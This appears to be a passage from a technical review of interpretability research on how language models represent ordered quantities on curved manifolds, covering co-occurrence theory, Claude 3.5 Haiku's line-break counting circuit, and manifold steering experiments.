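The example also explains ringing. Suppose an embedding has room for only five dimensions and keeps the waves with k = 0, 1 and 2. The similarity of two months d places apart becomes

[2 + 3.73 cos(πd/6) + 3 cos(πd/3)] / 12

Dividing by its value at d = 0, so that each month has a similarity of 1 with itself, gives:

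| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in the counts | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity with five dimensions | 1 | 0.77 | 0.27 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The counts are never negative and do not rise again with distance. The dip and the second rise appear because the faster waves that would have cancelled them are missing. The curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows the same ringing. A negative similarity between March and July, which are four months apart, therefore need not mean that a network represents them as opposites.

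### Formulas for loops and open sequences

In real text, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance. Karkada and colleagues place a concept's values on a scale from −1 to 1 and use σ for the distance over which co-occurrence falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. For a loop of N evenly spaced words, such as dates, the word at position x then has the coordinates

√(2/N) · [a₁ cos(πx), a₁ sin(πx), a₂ cos(2πx), a₂ sin(2πx), …]

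with aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)) when N is large. If σ corresponds to two months, the waves with two cycles a year have 39% as much variance as those with one, and the waves with three have 19%. The ripples are therefore smaller than the circle but not negligible.

A sequence of years has two ends, so whole numbers of cycles no longer fit. The coordinates alternate between sines and cosines:

[a₁ sin(k₁x), a₂ cos(k₂x), a₃ sin(k₃x), …]

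Each wave here has its average subtracted and is rescaled to a variance of 1 before multiplication by aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²kₙ²)). The kₙ satisfy

- kₙ = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σkₙ) for odd n
- kₙ = nπ/2 + arctan(kₙ / (1 + σ(1 + σ)kₙ²)) for even n

For example, if σ is a quarter of the whole range, or 80 years for 1700 to 2020, the first three waves complete 0.73, 1.11 and 1.62 cycles. The first rises through most of the period but falls slightly at each end, while the second is high in the middle and low towards the ends. Plotting these two against each other gives a horseshoe.

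The formulas also explain why linear probes can read dates and coordinates from curved representations. A probe adds up waves with suitable weights, and enough waves can approximate a straight line. For a concept with D dimensions on a regular grid that wraps around at its edges, Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe on the top r components can bring the squared error, as a share of the total variance, down to at most

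(6/π²) / [(r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2]

where V is the volume of a D-dimensional ball of radius 1. This holds for many points, provided that slower waves have larger eigenvalues. On a loop, one sine and cosine leave an error of 39%, and five pairs leave 11%. The error falls more slowly for maps, where halving the bound takes about four times as many components.

The coordinate is easier to predict for an open sequence than for a loop, because a loop's coordinate has to jump from its highest value to its lowest where the loop closes. In the example with years, the first wave alone would predict the year with an R² of 0.92, so we should expect a probe to predict the year well from a curve of this kind.

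### Embeddings and language models

Karkada and colleagues counted word co-occurrences in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, using a vocabulary of 25,000 words and a window of 16 words on either side. Co-occurrence among the months followed the exponential closely, except for each month's co-occurrence with itself. This exception is harmless because adding the same number to every diagonal entry shifts all eigenvalues equally without changing the eigenvectors.

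They estimated σ from the counts and compared the predicted curves with the embeddings. The months formed the predicted circle. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates formed a loop whose components followed the predicted waves. The years from 1700 to 2020 formed the predicted open curve, with kinks at the two world wars, which have an unusual number of Wikipedia articles. The uneven spacing that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2, with recent years further apart, also departs from the assumption that only the interval matters.

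The same shapes appeared in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, for prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Tokenization made the match imperfect in places. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations. For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory predicts components that vary gradually across the map, and Karkada and colleagues found such components in the word embeddings, in Gemma and in a text-embedding model. They judged these matches mainly from plots and chose the two parameters for the map by eye, but they report that the predicted patterns hardly depend on those parameters.

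The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves better than their absolute sizes. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of M's eigenvalues are negative in the Wikipedia data. Karkada and colleagues show that a weaker assumption gives the same waves.

### Seasonal words

The months might form a circle only because texts list them in order or mention neighbouring months together. Karkada and colleagues tested this by changing the counts so that every pair of months appeared together as often as chance would predict, which sets M to zero for those pairs. In the simplest version of the theory, an embedding with a dimension for every word would reproduce those zeros and lose the circle. But with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the co-occurrences that the researchers had removed.

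The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" appears near December more often than near August, and "beach" does the reverse. December and January therefore have similar relations to thousands of other words even if they never appear together. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. A word i that is most common at time tᵢ has the probability

P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

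where g is a bump that is highest at zero and averages out to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, the co-occurrence of any two of them depends only on the interval between their peaks. The table for all seasonal words, not just months, is then circulant. Its largest eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the researchers had changed only the 144 entries for pairs of months. With enough seasonal words, such a change barely affects the top eigenvectors.

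Further tests support this explanation. A table of only the 12 months and 10 seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, even with the co-occurrences between months removed. The order was not recovered when the number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words. The reconstruction improved as more words were added, and it improved faster with the 100 most seasonal words than with random ones.

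Prieto and colleagues had found "Christmas" on the winter side of their month circle, and their constructive interference depends on the same shared patterns. Their test for real networks attributes shapes among uncorrelated features to values that the network learned for its task. The removal experiment complicates this test. After the change to the counts, the months were uncorrelated with one another but still formed a circle because of their co-occurrence with other words. The test therefore has to account for correlations with everything else in the data. The addition and map tasks of Prieto and colleagues contained nothing else, so their results stand.

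Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "ski" also have positions on the circle, so it has more than 12 points. The points are still separate, one for each word, and the theory does not predict activations between them.

### Musical chords

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, extend the theory from calendar shifts to any symmetry group, meaning any set of reversible transformations that can be applied one after another, such as shifts, rotations and reflections. They prove that if co-occurrence stays the same under every transformation in a group, the coordinates of the embeddings come from the group's irreducible representations, which are the basic patterns that play the part of sines and cosines for that group. The size of each pattern depends on the text.

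They first repeated the result for the months of the year on a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. After aligning the prediction with the embeddings, they found an average cosine similarity of 0.96 between each month's predicted and actual positions in the first four components. Shuffling the names of the months reduced this to 0.35. The word "may" occurred about six times as often as the other months and was usually a verb, so they counted it only when it was next to a number or another month. This raised the average similarity from 0.90 to 0.96.

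Their new case was the 24 major and minor triads, which are chords of three notes, in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves a chord up or down the scale of 12 semitones, and inversion mirrors it, which swaps major and minor. If co-occurrence stays the same when both chords in a pair are transposed or inverted, 19 numbers determine the whole table of co-occurrences. A table restricted this way accounted for 82% of the variation in the real one, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. In the leading plane, both follow the circle of fifths, a standard ordering in music theory in which neighbouring chords are seven semitones apart. The predicted positions in this plane matched the embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, against 0.40 for shuffled chords. The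 similarity fell to 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two planes.

These scores are weaker evidence about learning than they seem, because Storan and colleagues computed the embeddings directly from the co-occurrence table instead of training them. If the table has the symmetry, the circles follow by algebra, so the scores measure how closely months and chords match that symmetry in real data.

A trained network is a better test. The same two circles appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained to fill in missing chords, with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.29 for shuffled chords. But the prediction used similarities between ChordBERT's own activations, in a layer chosen because its first two components had the expected pattern. The result shows that ChordBERT's activations have the symmetry, but not that the counts in its training data caused it.

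### The night sky

Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, reported a surface rather than a loop. They gave seven open-weights models prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They then predicted each object's position on the celestial sphere, the imaginary dome on which we see the stars, using a linear regression on a few principal components of the activations, fitted to the other objects. In six of the models, the best R² values ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, and typical errors fell to between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with a typical constellation radius of 10 to 15 degrees. They ruled out a flat star chart and a three-dimensional map that includes the distances to the stars, and asked whether co-occurrence could explain the sphere.

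Storan and colleagues reanalysed the same activations. If co-occurrence depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the theory predicts spherical harmonics, which are waves on the surface of a sphere. The three harmonics of degree 1 are the x, y and z coordinates of a point, so plotting them gives a sphere. The five harmonics of degree 2 vary faster over the surface, and the seven of degree 3 faster still. In five of the seven models, the leading components largely followed this sequence, with degree 1 first and then degree 2. A sixth, Mixtral, was borderline, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b showed little of the pattern.

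In Mistral Large 2, the average cosine similarity to the true positions was 0.92 for degree 1 and 0.73 for degree 2, compared with 0.12 and 0.17 for shuffled objects. Storan and colleagues conclude that the representation "is not a sphere", but the two descriptions are compatible, because the degree-1 harmonics trace a sphere and the higher ones bend it into more dimensions, just as faster waves bend the circle of months. The surface still has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but degrees 1 and 2 alone give it an extrinsic dimension of 8.

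The link to text is weaker. Storan and colleagues examined 24 old astronomy books and chose the four in which objects close together in the sky also tended to appear together in the text. Embeddings from these four matched the celestial sphere with a score of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled objects, though some agreement was to be expected given how they chose the books. In the Wikipedia sample, which is about 130 times as large, co-occurrence had almost no relation to position in the sky, partly because many star names have other meanings. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text like that in the four books would produce a match as close as the one in Mistral Large 2. The training data for a model of that size could plausibly include that much stargazing prose, but nobody has measured how much it contains.

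The sphere might also come from memorised coordinates. When asked directly, gpt-oss-120b placed over 70% of the objects within one degree of their true positions, yet it had the weakest sphere of the seven models. A model can therefore give accurate positions without these components showing them. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what purpose the much less precise sphere serves in the other models.

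### Trees instead of curves

Co-occurrence can produce nested groups as well as smooth shapes like the circle of months, depending on how the words relate to one another. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the theory to categories such as organism, animal and bird, where the distance between two words is the number of steps between them on a family tree of concepts. Words closer on the tree appeared together more often. The leading eigenvectors of such a co-occurrence table divide the tree into branches, first separating plants from animals and then birds from fish. Nava and Wyart found these divisions in word embeddings and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens.

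### The step to transformers

The proofs cover word embeddings, but a transformer computes a new activation for each token based on its context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) narrows this gap by showing that, in a simplified model of next-token prediction, concepts emerge as principal components of the training statistics. Karkada and colleagues suggest that language models learn simple statistics first and build more complex computations on top of them.

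Other evidence suggests that the explanation is incomplete. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes sequence models that had to memorise isolated facts from data with no redundancy to exploit. The models could have stored each association separately in no more space, but they arranged the items geometrically. A lack of space cannot explain this, although it explains why small embeddings keep only the slow waves.

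Context also changes the shapes. When Gemma 2 2B received only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, as it does in word embeddings. After "The month of the year is", the distortion faded from layer to layer and the circle became more regular. The celestial sphere depends even more on context. With general prompts, such as "the age of X is estimated to be", it almost vanished from the top eight components. Berdnikov and Liokumovich chose prompts about closeness in the night sky because those gave better results. A theory that gives each word one fixed vector cannot account for either effect.

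Even a complete account of where a shape comes from would not show that a model uses it. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that it calculates six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by moving halfway around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activations from a months question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to output the intermediate sum from the months question. The addition does use circles, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. The model adds at the final token, where a circle of answers becomes reliably detectable only several layers later.

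## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Llama 3.1 8B arranges the months in a circle but doesn't use the circle for month arithmetic. In October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku does compute with its manifolds. It represents the number of characters so far in a line of text on one curve and the width of the line on another, and compares the two to predict when a new line will start. Their study is the most complete account so far of how a language model computes with feature manifolds.

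### The task

Much of the text that language models learn from, including source code, email archives and court rulings, has lines of a fixed maximum width. A new line starts whenever the next word would not fit. To predict these breaks, a model needs the length of the current line, the maximum line length in the document, and the length of the next word. None of these lengths is given directly in the input. The model receives each token as an identification number, which does not show how many characters the token contains.

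In the study's main example, lines have at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the word "called". The obvious next word is "aluminum", which needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it. Only eight remain, so Haiku predicts a newline, the character that starts a new line.

The researchers took varied prose, removed its newlines and rewrapped it at 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the newlines with high probability by the third line.

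### A curve for the character count

The researchers first tried probes but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a blend of a token's position and the line width. They did better with a dictionary of ten million features from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They traced how these features influenced one another on the "aluminum" example. Two of the features active on "called" responded to character counts, one from about 35 to 55 and the other from about 45 to 65.

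The researchers averaged every feature's activation at each character count to find the rest of the family. Ten features had smooth, bump-shaped tuning curves that together covered the line. The curves overlap, so two features are active at most of the counts. The curves are also wider at higher counts, so Haiku distinguishes 10 characters from 15 better than 110 from 115.

The researchers also studied the activations directly by averaging the residual stream after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Applying PCA to the 150 averages produced the six-dimensional curve mentioned earlier. In the first three components it resembles a helix, and in the next three it twists in a more complicated way. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone followed the same curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions. As with the curve neurons, the relative strengths of two neighbouring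 features show where between them the value lies.

The linear probe mentioned earlier could reach an R² of 0.985 on this curve because a linear probe measures position along one direction and ignores perpendicular variation. On the helix (cos t, sin t, t), for example, a probe along the third axis recovers t exactly, although the points also circle in the other two dimensions. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 still leaves a typical error of about five characters, enough to misjudge whether a short word fits.

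Character counts are whole numbers, so the continuity claim means only that there are no gaps between consecutive counts. The averages cannot establish this, because they would change gradually even if each activation jumped between a few fixed points. The overlap between features is better evidence. On the word "called", two neighbouring features are active at once, so that single activation lies between their directions.

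Dictionaries of different sizes contained count features with very similar tuning curves, which is surprising given the feature splitting seen in other dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line fixes the position of the first feature, and therefore the positions of the others. They did see another kind of splitting, in which three features covered the same range of about 20 to 45 characters. One was active at all line widths, another mainly in long lines, and the third mainly when the line was nearly full.

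### Testing whether the model uses the curve

Two experiments tested whether Haiku uses the curve. In the first, the researchers removed the curve's dimensions from the activations in one early layer. Haiku's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline and hardly changed elsewhere. Removing the same number of random dimensions did not have this effect. Such an experiment can mislead if other features share the removed dimensions. The researchers think this is unlikely here because count features are active on nearly every token and would constantly interfere with anything else stored in those dimensions.

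The second experiment changed the count on the "aluminum" example. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three early layers, at both "called" and the word before it, where they set the count six characters lower to keep the two consistent. If Haiku uses the count on the curve, a count of 40 or less should leave room for "aluminum" and prevent the line break. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to switch Haiku between breaking the line and continuing it. This is stronger evidence than the removal, though it comes from a single prompt.

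### Building the curve

Haiku has to calculate the count from the lengths of the tokens. These lengths are already encoded in the embeddings, the vectors the model assigns to tokens before the first layer. When the researchers averaged the embeddings by token length, from 1 to 14 characters, the averages formed a rough circle with a ripple.

Attention heads then add up the lengths, using weighted averages over the current and earlier tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way for one head to count. The head gives a small fixed weight, say 0.02, to each token since the last newline and the remaining weight to the newline itself. The newline contributes nothing, and each token after it contributes a vector in the same direction, with a length equal to its number of characters. After tokens of 6 and 4 characters, the output has length 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. The output would therefore move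 along a single ray in proportion to the count for up to 50 tokens, when the newline has no weight left to give up.

The real heads are cruder, and each does only part of the computation. At the start of a line, each head attends only to the newline. After a few tokens, it begins to spread its attention over a limited number of recent tokens. Different heads start doing this at different points in the line.

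One head in the first layer attends to the newline for about four tokens. During this time, its output points towards counts of 5 to 20 and away from counts of 30 to 80. Once the head no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must contain about eight tokens, and the output points towards a count of about 40. The output shifts towards lower counts if the recent tokens are short and towards higher counts if they are long.

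The output of each head in the first layer stays close to a single ray, but the sum of several outputs can curve. If one head's output grows over the first 20 characters and then levels off, while another's grows from 20 to 40 characters in a different direction, their sum moves in the first direction and then turns towards the second. The five most important heads in the first layer together predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. Heads in the second layer start from the first layer's estimate, and their outputs are already curved. The representation becomes more sharply tuned from layer to layer.

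This part of the account leaves out the MLPs, the other main component of a transformer layer. The researchers omitted them because attention affected the count about four times as much.

### Comparing the count with the line width

At each newline, Haiku represents the width of the line that just ended, on a curve similar to the one for the count. To compute how much room is left, it has to compare the count at the current token with the width stored at an earlier newline. An attention head can make this comparison when it computes its attention weights. The head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query and each earlier token's activation by another to get a key. Tokens whose keys have the largest dot products with the query receive the most attention.

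In the residual stream, the vectors for a character count and a line width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, but even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head, which they call a boundary head, whose matrices raise the highest similarity to nearly 1 and align each count best with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the newline when the line is almost full. In a random head from the same layer, the similarities showed almost no pattern.

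A flat circle shows how the shift works. Suppose a count of i characters and a width of k characters lie at angles ωi and ωk, where ω is the angle per character. If the head rotates the counts forward by an angle of ωε, the dot product becomes

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

This is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width, so the same rotation works for lines of 40 and 140 characters.

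However, a flat circle distinguishes nearby character counts poorly, as it did orientations. At 2 degrees per character, moving 15 characters from the target lowers the dot product only from 1 to 0.87. Adding waves that turn two and three times as fast, and averaging the three dot products, lowers it to 0.46.

This works only if a linear map can slide the curve along itself. Most tightly wound curves don't allow this, but a curve made of several waves does, because the map can rotate each wave by its own angle. Haiku's curve is close to this kind. Waves explained at most 10% less of its variance than the same number of principal components. They would not fit exactly, because the spacing between counts changes along the line.

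Haiku has several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three, each with a different offset. One head is not enough, because its output can be nearly the same for two different numbers of characters remaining, such as 5 and 17 for one of the heads. That head's output varies most from 0 to 10 and from 15 to 20 characters remaining, a second head's from 10 to 20, and a third's from 5 to 15. Each head's output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum is an evenly spaced curve in two dimensions, which capture 92% of the variance. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers correctly predicted that there had to be others to bend the output.

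This second curve represents the number of characters remaining. Removing its two dimensions again harmed mainly the prediction of newlines, and replacing the number it represents with another changed the probability of a line break in the "aluminum" example.

It is unknown how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate. It might use the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines.

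### Deciding whether the next word fits

In the last step, the model compares the space left on the line with the length of the next word. Some features are active only when the likely next word is too long to fit, and these raise the probability of a newline. Others are active when the word just fits, and these lower it. In the "aluminum" example, the most influential feature was one that predicts a newline, and its two strongest inputs were a feature for the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

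Gurnee and colleagues took activations from about 90% of the way through the model and averaged them for each number of characters remaining in the line, i, and for each length of the next token, j, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lay on gently curved paths in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Because the subspaces are nearly perpendicular, the model can recover the difference i − j, and a plane separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. If both numbers pushed the activation in the same direction, an 8-character word with 10 characters of room would produce the same activation as a 10-character word with 8 characters of room.

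On real text, this plane predicted line breaks with an AUC of 0.91. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen place with a line break scores higher than a randomly chosen place without one, so guessing would give 0.5. Some of the error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word, and some comes from reducing the decision to three dimensions.

This is the least complete step of the account. The plane uses the length of the next token, but many words consist of several tokens, and the study doesn't explain how Haiku handles them. It does rule out a method in which Haiku transfers to the newline the probability of every word that is too long to fit, because Haiku's predictions at the end of a line differed too much from its predictions for the same text without newlines.

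### Why the curve needs several dimensions

A curve through several dimensions can represent many counts with activations of similar length, because it separates them by direction. If a model instead represented counts along a single direction, larger counts would need larger activations. Neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to be distinguished despite noise, so the largest of 150 counts would need a very large activation. Transformers also rescale activations to a standard size before most computations, which removes much of the difference in length.

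The other problem is comparing the count with the line width. If an attention head receives each as a single number, it can scale them, shift them and multiply the results. For a given width, the product then rises or falls steadily with the count, so it cannot peak just before the end of the line. Some one-dimensional schemes could avoid this problem, though not the problem of resolution. For example, a head that always attends to the last newline could copy the width to the current token, where a later layer could subtract the count from it.

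At the other extreme, a model could give each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction. This would use many dimensions, and it would make small errors harmful, because the representation of 43 characters would be no closer to that of 42 than to that of 120.

Six dimensions are a compromise between these extremes. The researchers illustrated this compromise by simulating a sequence of 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space. They joined the ends of the sequence into a loop to avoid edge effects. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side, to keep similar counts together, and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop, and their similarities showed ringing, as Haiku's do. With more dimensions or a smaller range of attraction, the loop became more curved and the ringing stronger. In three dimensions, the points formed a curve like the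 seam of a baseball.

The simulation shows that ripples appear whenever many ordered points are packed into a few dimensions. It contains no text or language model, so it can't show why Haiku learned its curve. The theory based on word co-occurrence derives similar shapes from the statistics of words, but character counts, which aren't words and which Haiku has to calculate, lie on the same kind of curve. We therefore can't tell from a rippled shape alone where a representation came from.

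### Inputs that disrupt the count

The researchers also tested their account by changing only the text. While studying the counting heads on other data, they noticed that some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attended to "@@" instead. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, "@@" marks the start of a section, and it can make sense to count from a place other than the newline.

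When the researchers inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and Haiku no longer predicted the newline properly. The researchers compare the effect to visual illusions in which extra marks make a line look longer or shorter.

They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same place. Most lowered the probability of a newline somewhat from its original 0.79, but a newline was still the top prediction. A few had a large effect, and most of these were also common in code, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention away from the newlines tended to disrupt the prediction more.

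The effect also appeared when the researchers asked Haiku to compare the lengths of two lines, and it did not depend on the order of the choices. When the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, Haiku chose the other line as shorter, as expected if the count restarts at "@@". These tests support the claim about which tokens the heads count from. They are weaker evidence for the curve, since a model that counted along a single direction could make the same mistake.

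### Two descriptions of the same object

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same object. The count can be described by which features are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. Both also describe the same computation. A boundary head applies the same matrix to every activation, so its effect on the ten feature directions determines its effect on any mixture of them, including all the points in between. The features reconstruct the curve closely but not exactly, and the two descriptions match only to that extent.

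The description in terms of curves is simpler than the one in terms of features. If there were ten features for the count and ten for the width, a full description of one boundary head in terms of features would list 100 interactions, while in terms of the curves the head performs one rotation. The researchers call this extra complexity a "complexity tax", because a description in terms of features can be true and still make the computation look much more complicated than it is.

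The researchers do not conclude that dictionaries should be given up. They write that without the features, they would not have known to treat the width and the count as separate quantities, or to look for the width at the newlines. But the features were confusing at first. Dozens of them seemed to be vaguely about newlines, and the researchers understood their roles only after measuring them on text wrapped at known widths.

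The geometric description depended on the number of characters in a line being easy to calculate, which let the researchers label every token and average the activations for each count. Most concepts have no such numerical scale. Even in this study, they described the choice of the next word only in terms of features. They call the result an existence proof, not a general recipe, and ask for methods that find such curves without labels.

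Because the two descriptions agree, the study also provides only limited evidence about whether features are "really" discrete or continuous. The ten features are not an arbitrary choice, since dictionaries of several sizes contained nearly the same ones. But the model's weights act on the residual stream, not on the dictionary, and the experiments don't establish that the ten directions have a special role in the model.

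### Other models and other tasks

The original study covered one task in one model whose weights are not public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the analysis in open-weights models, using web text wrapped at 150 characters:

| Model | Newlines predicted correctly | Best R² for the count | Variance in top three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
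| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 | 78.8% |

In the models other than GPT-2, the counts lay in order along smooth curves, and dictionary features for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B had bump-shaped tuning curves like Haiku's. In every model, the count was easiest to read in the third layer or later, whereas Haiku has a good estimate after two layers. Training data seems to matter more than size, since the largest GPT-2 predicted far fewer newlines than the smaller Pythia 410M. A readable count is also not enough to predict newlines well, since a probe reads the count about equally well in both Pythia models but the larger one predicts newlines much better.

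In three of the models, the helix completed one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character width of the wrapped lines. The slowest waves in any smooth sequence are about as long as the sequence, so the period probably reflects the researchers' choice of width rather than a unit the models use. T-Tech did not intervene on the activations, so these results don't show that the models use the curves.

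Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism for other tasks in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in one layer responded most strongly over different but overlapping ranges of distance from the end of the sentence. The same heads were active when the model had to infer the length from earlier examples, as with random strings of equal length. In that case, the target lengths and current positions lay on two curves with ringing, which aligned where position and target matched, at least in two of the three heads.

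Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text and found these heads' outputs signalling an approaching end near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and table cells, and in haikus, so the mechanism is not limited to line breaks or to Claude. However, the evidence for the curves in Llama comes from comparing activations. The interventions showed where the model stores the target length, but did not move it along the curve.

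Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, intervened on the line-breaking curve in Llama 3.1 8B. Three components captured 96.8% of the variance among the average activations for each character count. Removing those three dimensions made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random ones had little effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards a perfect helix, without training the model to predict line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on line breaks.

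The cleaner curve seems to explain only part of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied just the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement must have come from changes outside the helix's three dimensions. Ordinary training also improved the model most, while barely changing how well the activations fitted a helix. The original model made its largest errors when it had seen only one to three earlier lines, so its main weakness may be estimating the width rather than counting characters.

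## Moving activations along a manifold to test its effect on behaviour

The experiments on line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, weekdays in Mistral 7B and release years in Llama 2 tested the use claim by changing the value that an activation represents. Most of them switched directly from one value to another. Replacing the average activation for 42 characters with the one for 30 shows that the model uses the count, but it would work equally well if the counts were unrelated points in activation space. Researchers have to move activations through the points between two values to learn whether the path matters.

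### Straight and curved paths

Suppose a network represents an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher wants to move an activation from 0 degrees, at (1, 0), to 90 degrees, at (0, 1). The usual steering method adds a growing multiple of the difference between the two points, so the activation moves in a straight line. Halfway along, it is at (0.5, 0.5), about 0.71 from the centre. If the two points are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself, which represents no angle. Moving the activation along the circle keeps it at a distance of 1 from the centre and takes it through every angle in between.

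In the 90-degree case, the midpoint still points towards 45 degrees, so on Olah's account it is a weak version of the right value. Chords between distant points are a bigger problem. Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart on an evenly spaced circle of weekdays. The middle fifth of the chord between them covers 82 of those degrees, including the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday, and lies less than a third of the radius from the centre. An activation that moves along the chord at a constant speed therefore stays near Monday's angle, passes quickly through those for Tuesday and Wednesday, and then stays near Thursday's.

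On a rippled loop, even the direction of the chord's midpoint is wrong. With the four coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ), the midpoint between 0 and 90 degrees is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0), while 45 degrees is at (0.71, 0.71, 0, 1). The faster wave cancels out at the midpoint, so no rescaling can put the midpoint on the loop, and its cosine similarity to the closest point on the loop is only 0.71.

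A simple measure of how much a path bends is its length divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. On a circle, this ratio is 1.11 for points 90 degrees apart and 1.57 for opposite points. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this ratio in language models and found that it varied between concepts. Their nonlinear steering method outperformed a linear one, especially where the ratio was high.

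### Weekdays, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two kinds of path. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and similar questions about months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They took the activations at the last token in layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 principal components, and averaged them across questions with the same correct answer. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the averages, closed for weekdays and months and open for letters and ages.

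They also needed a standard for natural behaviour, by which they mean the model's outputs without any intervention. When the correct answer is Friday, Llama gives most of the probability to Friday and some of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged these probabilities for each correct answer and fitted a second curve through the averages, which they call the behaviour manifold. They measured the distance between two sets of probabilities, p and q, as

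d = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is 0 if the two sets are identical and grows as they overlap less. For example, an even split between Monday and Thursday is 0.35 away from certainty about Monday.

For up to 50 pairs of values in each task, they moved the activation from one value to the other in 50 steps. At each step they measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, and they added up the distances:

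| Task | Total distance, curved path | Total distance, straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On the curved path, the probability moved through the values in order, for instance from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes received more probability than any single day or month. For weekdays, the straight path's total is only about 0.02 per step, probably because the jump is short and the output is close to an ordinary answer before and after it.

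They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a sequence of outputs along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths bent towards the curve they had fitted to the activations. For weekdays, the match with that curve had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The match was about as good for months and letters but weaker for ages, at 0.47 against 0.24. The search ended up near the activations the model normally uses, which is informative because other activations might have produced the same outputs.

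### How much of the effect comes from curvature

When steering along the curved path, Wurgaft and colleagues replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, but along the straight path they replaced the whole activation. The two methods therefore differed in more than the shape of the path, and it is hard to say which one this favours.

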